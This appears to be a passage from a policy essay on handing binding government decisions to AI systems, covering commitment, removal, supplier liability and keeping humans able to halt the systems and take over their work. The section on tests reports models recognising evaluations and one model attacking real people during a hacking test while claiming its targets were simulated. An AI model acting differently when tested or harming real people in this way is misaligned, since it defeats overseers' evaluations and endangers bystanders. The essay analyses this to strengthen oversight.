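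Politicians were most likely to go beyond threats when a single government could change the law and would benefit quickly. Some European governments moved control of prices from regulators back to ministries to avoid unpopular increases or protect domestic companies. Some Latin American governments made their central banks finance budget deficits. But many of these changes were small, temporary or later undone. None of the five largest European countries abolished a regulator outright, though some merged regulators into new agencies, usually with more powers than the old ones.

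Politicians were more likely to threaten an insulated body without acting when several governments had to agree, as with an international court, or when the body had powerful allies. European regulators, for instance, could count on EU law and the European Commission. Thatcher and colleagues also point out that politicians who abolish such a body lose someone to blame for unpopular decisions.

Politicians can weaken a body without changing its legal powers by leaving seats empty, cutting its budget, forcing out its head or ignoring its rulings. The United States under President Trump refused to approve new members of the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which stopped the body from working. A minister could weaken an AI system in similar ways, by refusing to pay for its maintenance, cutting off some of its data or telling officials not to carry out its decisions. The system would still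 be in charge by law, and voters would find it hard to tell who was actually making the decisions.

It is less clear whether AI systems would be as hard to remove as the bodies in these studies. Central bankers have colleagues abroad and economists at home who speak up for them. A system that opens reservoir gates would have no profession to defend it, although the company that sells it would have a strong interest in keeping the contract. Some bodies came under attack for failing and others for doing too much. Energy regulators in Britain and Italy annoyed governments by not bringing prices down, while human rights courts annoyed them by taking on more cases. A good record might therefore not protect an AI system.

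### The president and the Federal Reserve

Dismissing the people in charge is often easier than changing the law. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court reached opposite results in two cases about when a president may dismiss officials.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The commission enforces competition and consumer law, and Congress had allowed presidents to dismiss its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The majority reasoned that the commissioners use the president's power to carry out the law, so they must answer to the president, who answers to the voters.

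In August 2025, President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038, over allegations of mortgage fraud. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before in the bank's 111-year history. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that a president can dismiss a governor only for cause, and must first explain the evidence and give the governor a chance to reply. Trump had not done so, and Cook could stay in office while the case continued.

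The Federal Reserve's protection still has gaps. The court didn't define "cause", though it said the threshold is substantial and depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's work. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* points out that this leaves Trump free to try again with better grounds. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, adds that the court didn't settle how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use while its governors have this protection. That could matter for its supervision of banks, which looks more like ordinary regulation than setting interest rates does.

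For now, the Federal Reserve is the only exception to the general rule in *Slaughter*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Congress could still end the governors' protection against removal without cause, or spell out what counts as cause.

Neither case was about AI, but together they affect where in the United States an AI system with binding authority could provide a credible commitment. The system would be only as independent as the people who can order changes to it. Those people have some protection from dismissal at the Federal Reserve, but at most other agencies the president can dismiss them at will. Congress might try to ban changes to the system, but a court that wants the president to control everyone who carries out the law would probably object to software the president couldn't control.

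A legislature could adapt the procedure in *Cook* by requiring a minister who wants to retrain an AI system to publish the reasons and the evidence, and to let an independent auditor reply before the change takes effect. The minister could still change the system, but would find it harder to disguise a change of policy as a repair.

### Easy to revoke or hard to revoke

The more power a government has to take a decision back, the less believable its commitment is. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, describes a trade-off in which giving an agent more independence makes the commitment more credible but also makes it easier for the agent to use its power against the government. He adds that the obstacles that make a commitment hard to break also make it hard to establish.

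A commitment that is too easy to escape achieves little. In 1985 the US Congress passed a law that was supposed to balance the budget by 1991 through automatic spending cuts. But Congress exempted important programmes and later changed the timetable, and the 1991 deficit was $265 billion.

The earlier inflation example can put rough numbers on the trade-off. Suppose an AI system always keeps inflation at zero, but each year, after people have agreed their wages, the government might take over and set interest rates as it likes. People know how likely this is and allow for it.

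| Yearly chance that the government takes over | Inflation people expect | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.07% | 1.03 |
| 25% | 0.18% | 1.09 |
| 50% | 0.40% | 1.20 |
| Certain | 1% | 1.50 |

Full commitment cuts the loss by 0.5, and a 10 per cent chance of a takeover removes only about a fifteenth of that reduction, so an imperfect commitment can still be worth having. But keeping the chance at 10 per cent is difficult, because in this model the government is tempted to take over every year.

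Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the system develops a serious fault, which does society 0.5 units of harm for every month it continues. If the government can stop the system within a month, the average harm is 0.025 units a year. If repealing the law takes two years, the average harm is 0.6 units a year, which is more than the whole benefit of the commitment.

A government can avoid much of this conflict through its choice of who decides after the system stops. If control of interest rates passes to the finance minister, a minister who wants higher inflation has a strong reason to claim the system is faulty. If it passes to an independent committee with the same inflation target, the minister gains almost nothing from a false alarm. The government can then allow the system to be suspended quickly while keeping the process for changing its goal slow. This works only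 if the minister can't appoint a friendly committee shortly beforehand, so the rules on dismissing central bankers would matter even if software set the rates.

The delay for changing the goal can also be fairly short. In the example, the government is tempted because people have already agreed their wages. If most wage agreements last a year, a new goal that takes effect after a year can't catch many people by surprise. Commitments that people rely on for longer, such as a promise not to build a levee, would need a longer delay.

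Sánchez-Cuenca himself would object to part of this, because he accepts commitments that make democracy work but not those that put economic outcomes beyond the reach of elections. He counts independent central banks among the second kind. His objection is weaker if voters can change the target within a year than if they need a constitutional amendment.

### Who pays when an AI system is wrong

A government can remove a faulty AI system but can't deter it with the threat of a lost career, so penalties have to deter the supplier instead. Suppose extra testing would cost a supplier $2 million and reduce the chance of a serious failure from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The supplier gains from the testing only if a failure would cost it more than $50 million. If the contract limits its liability to one year's fee of $10 million, the supplier has little reason to do the tests unless it also expects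 to lose other customers after a failure.

A model's mistakes can also spread further, because one model can do many jobs at once. Suppose 500 caseworkers decide a million benefit claims a year, and one of them misreads a rule that affects 5 per cent of claims. That caseworker will get about 100 claims wrong, whereas a model that decides all the claims and misreads the same rule will get 50,000 wrong. The model's mistakes are easier to find and correct, because the agency can rerun every affected case once it knows about the error, although Robodebt is a warning that agencies may not want to look for errors.

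The same scale makes a system harder to remove. If one model handles benefits, taxes and licences, a minister who discovers a fault in the benefits decisions may have to choose between tolerating it and stopping all three. A newer version from the same company could have the same fault. A government would be in a stronger position if it could suspend the model in one job at a time and had a second supplier, or its own staff, ready to take over. Keeping that backup ready costs money every year and looks wasteful while the model is working well.

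The supplier also has some power, because it may update the model or stop supporting an old version when this suits its other customers. A legislature could then repeal the mandate but could not keep the system it originally approved. The contract would need to let the agency refuse an update, keep the approved version running and hold the records that a replacement would need. Otherwise the supplier would have a say in public decisions without any law giving it one.

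### Tests that a system may recognise

A government will want to test a system before giving it binding authority, but the system may behave better if it suspects a test, as job candidates do at interviews. There is worrying evidence that AI systems can suspect this. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

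A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may still behave as it would otherwise. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer cheema highlights a more demanding measure, the share of transcripts in which a review of the model's internal workings linked its awareness of being tested to a definite choice. In Anthropic's own automated audits, that share was 43 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

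The uncertainty could matter a lot. If a system behaves well in 100 tests, we can be fairly confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 3 per cent of similar cases. But suppose it suspected it was being tested in 96 of them. In the worst case, those 96 results are no evidence of how it normally behaves, and the remaining four are consistent with misbehaviour in as many as half of all cases. The truth is probably somewhere in between, but we can't work out where from the tests alone.

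Suspecting a test can also make a system behave worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied an incident in which an earlier Anthropic model, during a test of its hacking skills, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. When they recreated the situation, the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

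A benefits system might mistake a real family for a made-up case. Test results are therefore weak evidence for giving a system authority over serious decisions, and auditors should rely more on the decisions it makes in real cases. They could check a random sample of these each month, including those that nobody has appealed. For licence renewals, this should be enough to catch most problems before they do much harm. Monthly checks are much less reassuring for rare emergencies, because the first real case may matter most.

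### Stopping the system and doing its work

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a central system that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is a useful safeguard, especially against a system that is doing damage quickly. But if a system that pays benefits is stopped, people don't get their money, whereas researchers mostly just lose time when a research job stops.

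Taking back power in government therefore requires, besides an off switch, someone with the legal right to order its use. Someone else needs the right to make the decisions that follow, along with the records and skill to make them well. In Flint, a halt order within 35 seconds would have left the city without water. The city needed another supply and someone willing to use their authority.

Skill is the hardest of these to keep. In August 2026, people who study handing decisions to AI discussed whether AI systems might later hand power back. A well-meaning system might do so if it concluded that people had been wrong to give it authority, perhaps because too few of them had agreed or because they had exaggerated the dangers that made it seem necessary. It might also hand power back once it had finished its job, or if it realised that it couldn't remain trustworthy as it became more capable.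 It might even discover that its own values had gone wrong and be honest enough to say so. The practical conclusion was that people shouldn't dismantle their institutions in the meantime.

This is a reason to keep the institutions, but a weak reason to expect the system to give power back. People would most want a system with bad values to return power, but such a system is also the least likely to do so. It is most plausible that a system will return power when its task has an obvious end, such as running a medical stockpile until a pandemic is over. Even then, the law should end the mandate on a fixed date and not leave the choice to the system.

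One reply was that keeping institutions formally in place isn't enough, because their staff would forget how to do the work. After a handover, they would mostly answer the system's questions and review its proposals. Reviewing a plan uses different skills from making one, and people learn to judge difficult work partly by doing it. Agencies also tend to hand over the most expensive decisions first, which are often the ones that taught their staff the most. Nobody would notice the loss while the system was working well, because reviewers can sound competent long after they can no longer do the job themselves.

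This reply is convincing, although nobody has measured how quickly a whole agency loses its skills in this way. An agency could protect itself by giving its staff some of the real decisions. The river officials make the right call on 70 days in 100, and the system does so on 90. If the officials decided on 10 of every 100 days, chosen at random, they would get 7 right instead of the system's 9, so the authority would make two more mistakes in every 100 days. In return, it would keep people who could run the gates without the system, and it would find out each year how good they still were. It should exclude the biggest storms from the random selection and use drills for those, because one wrong call could flood the town.
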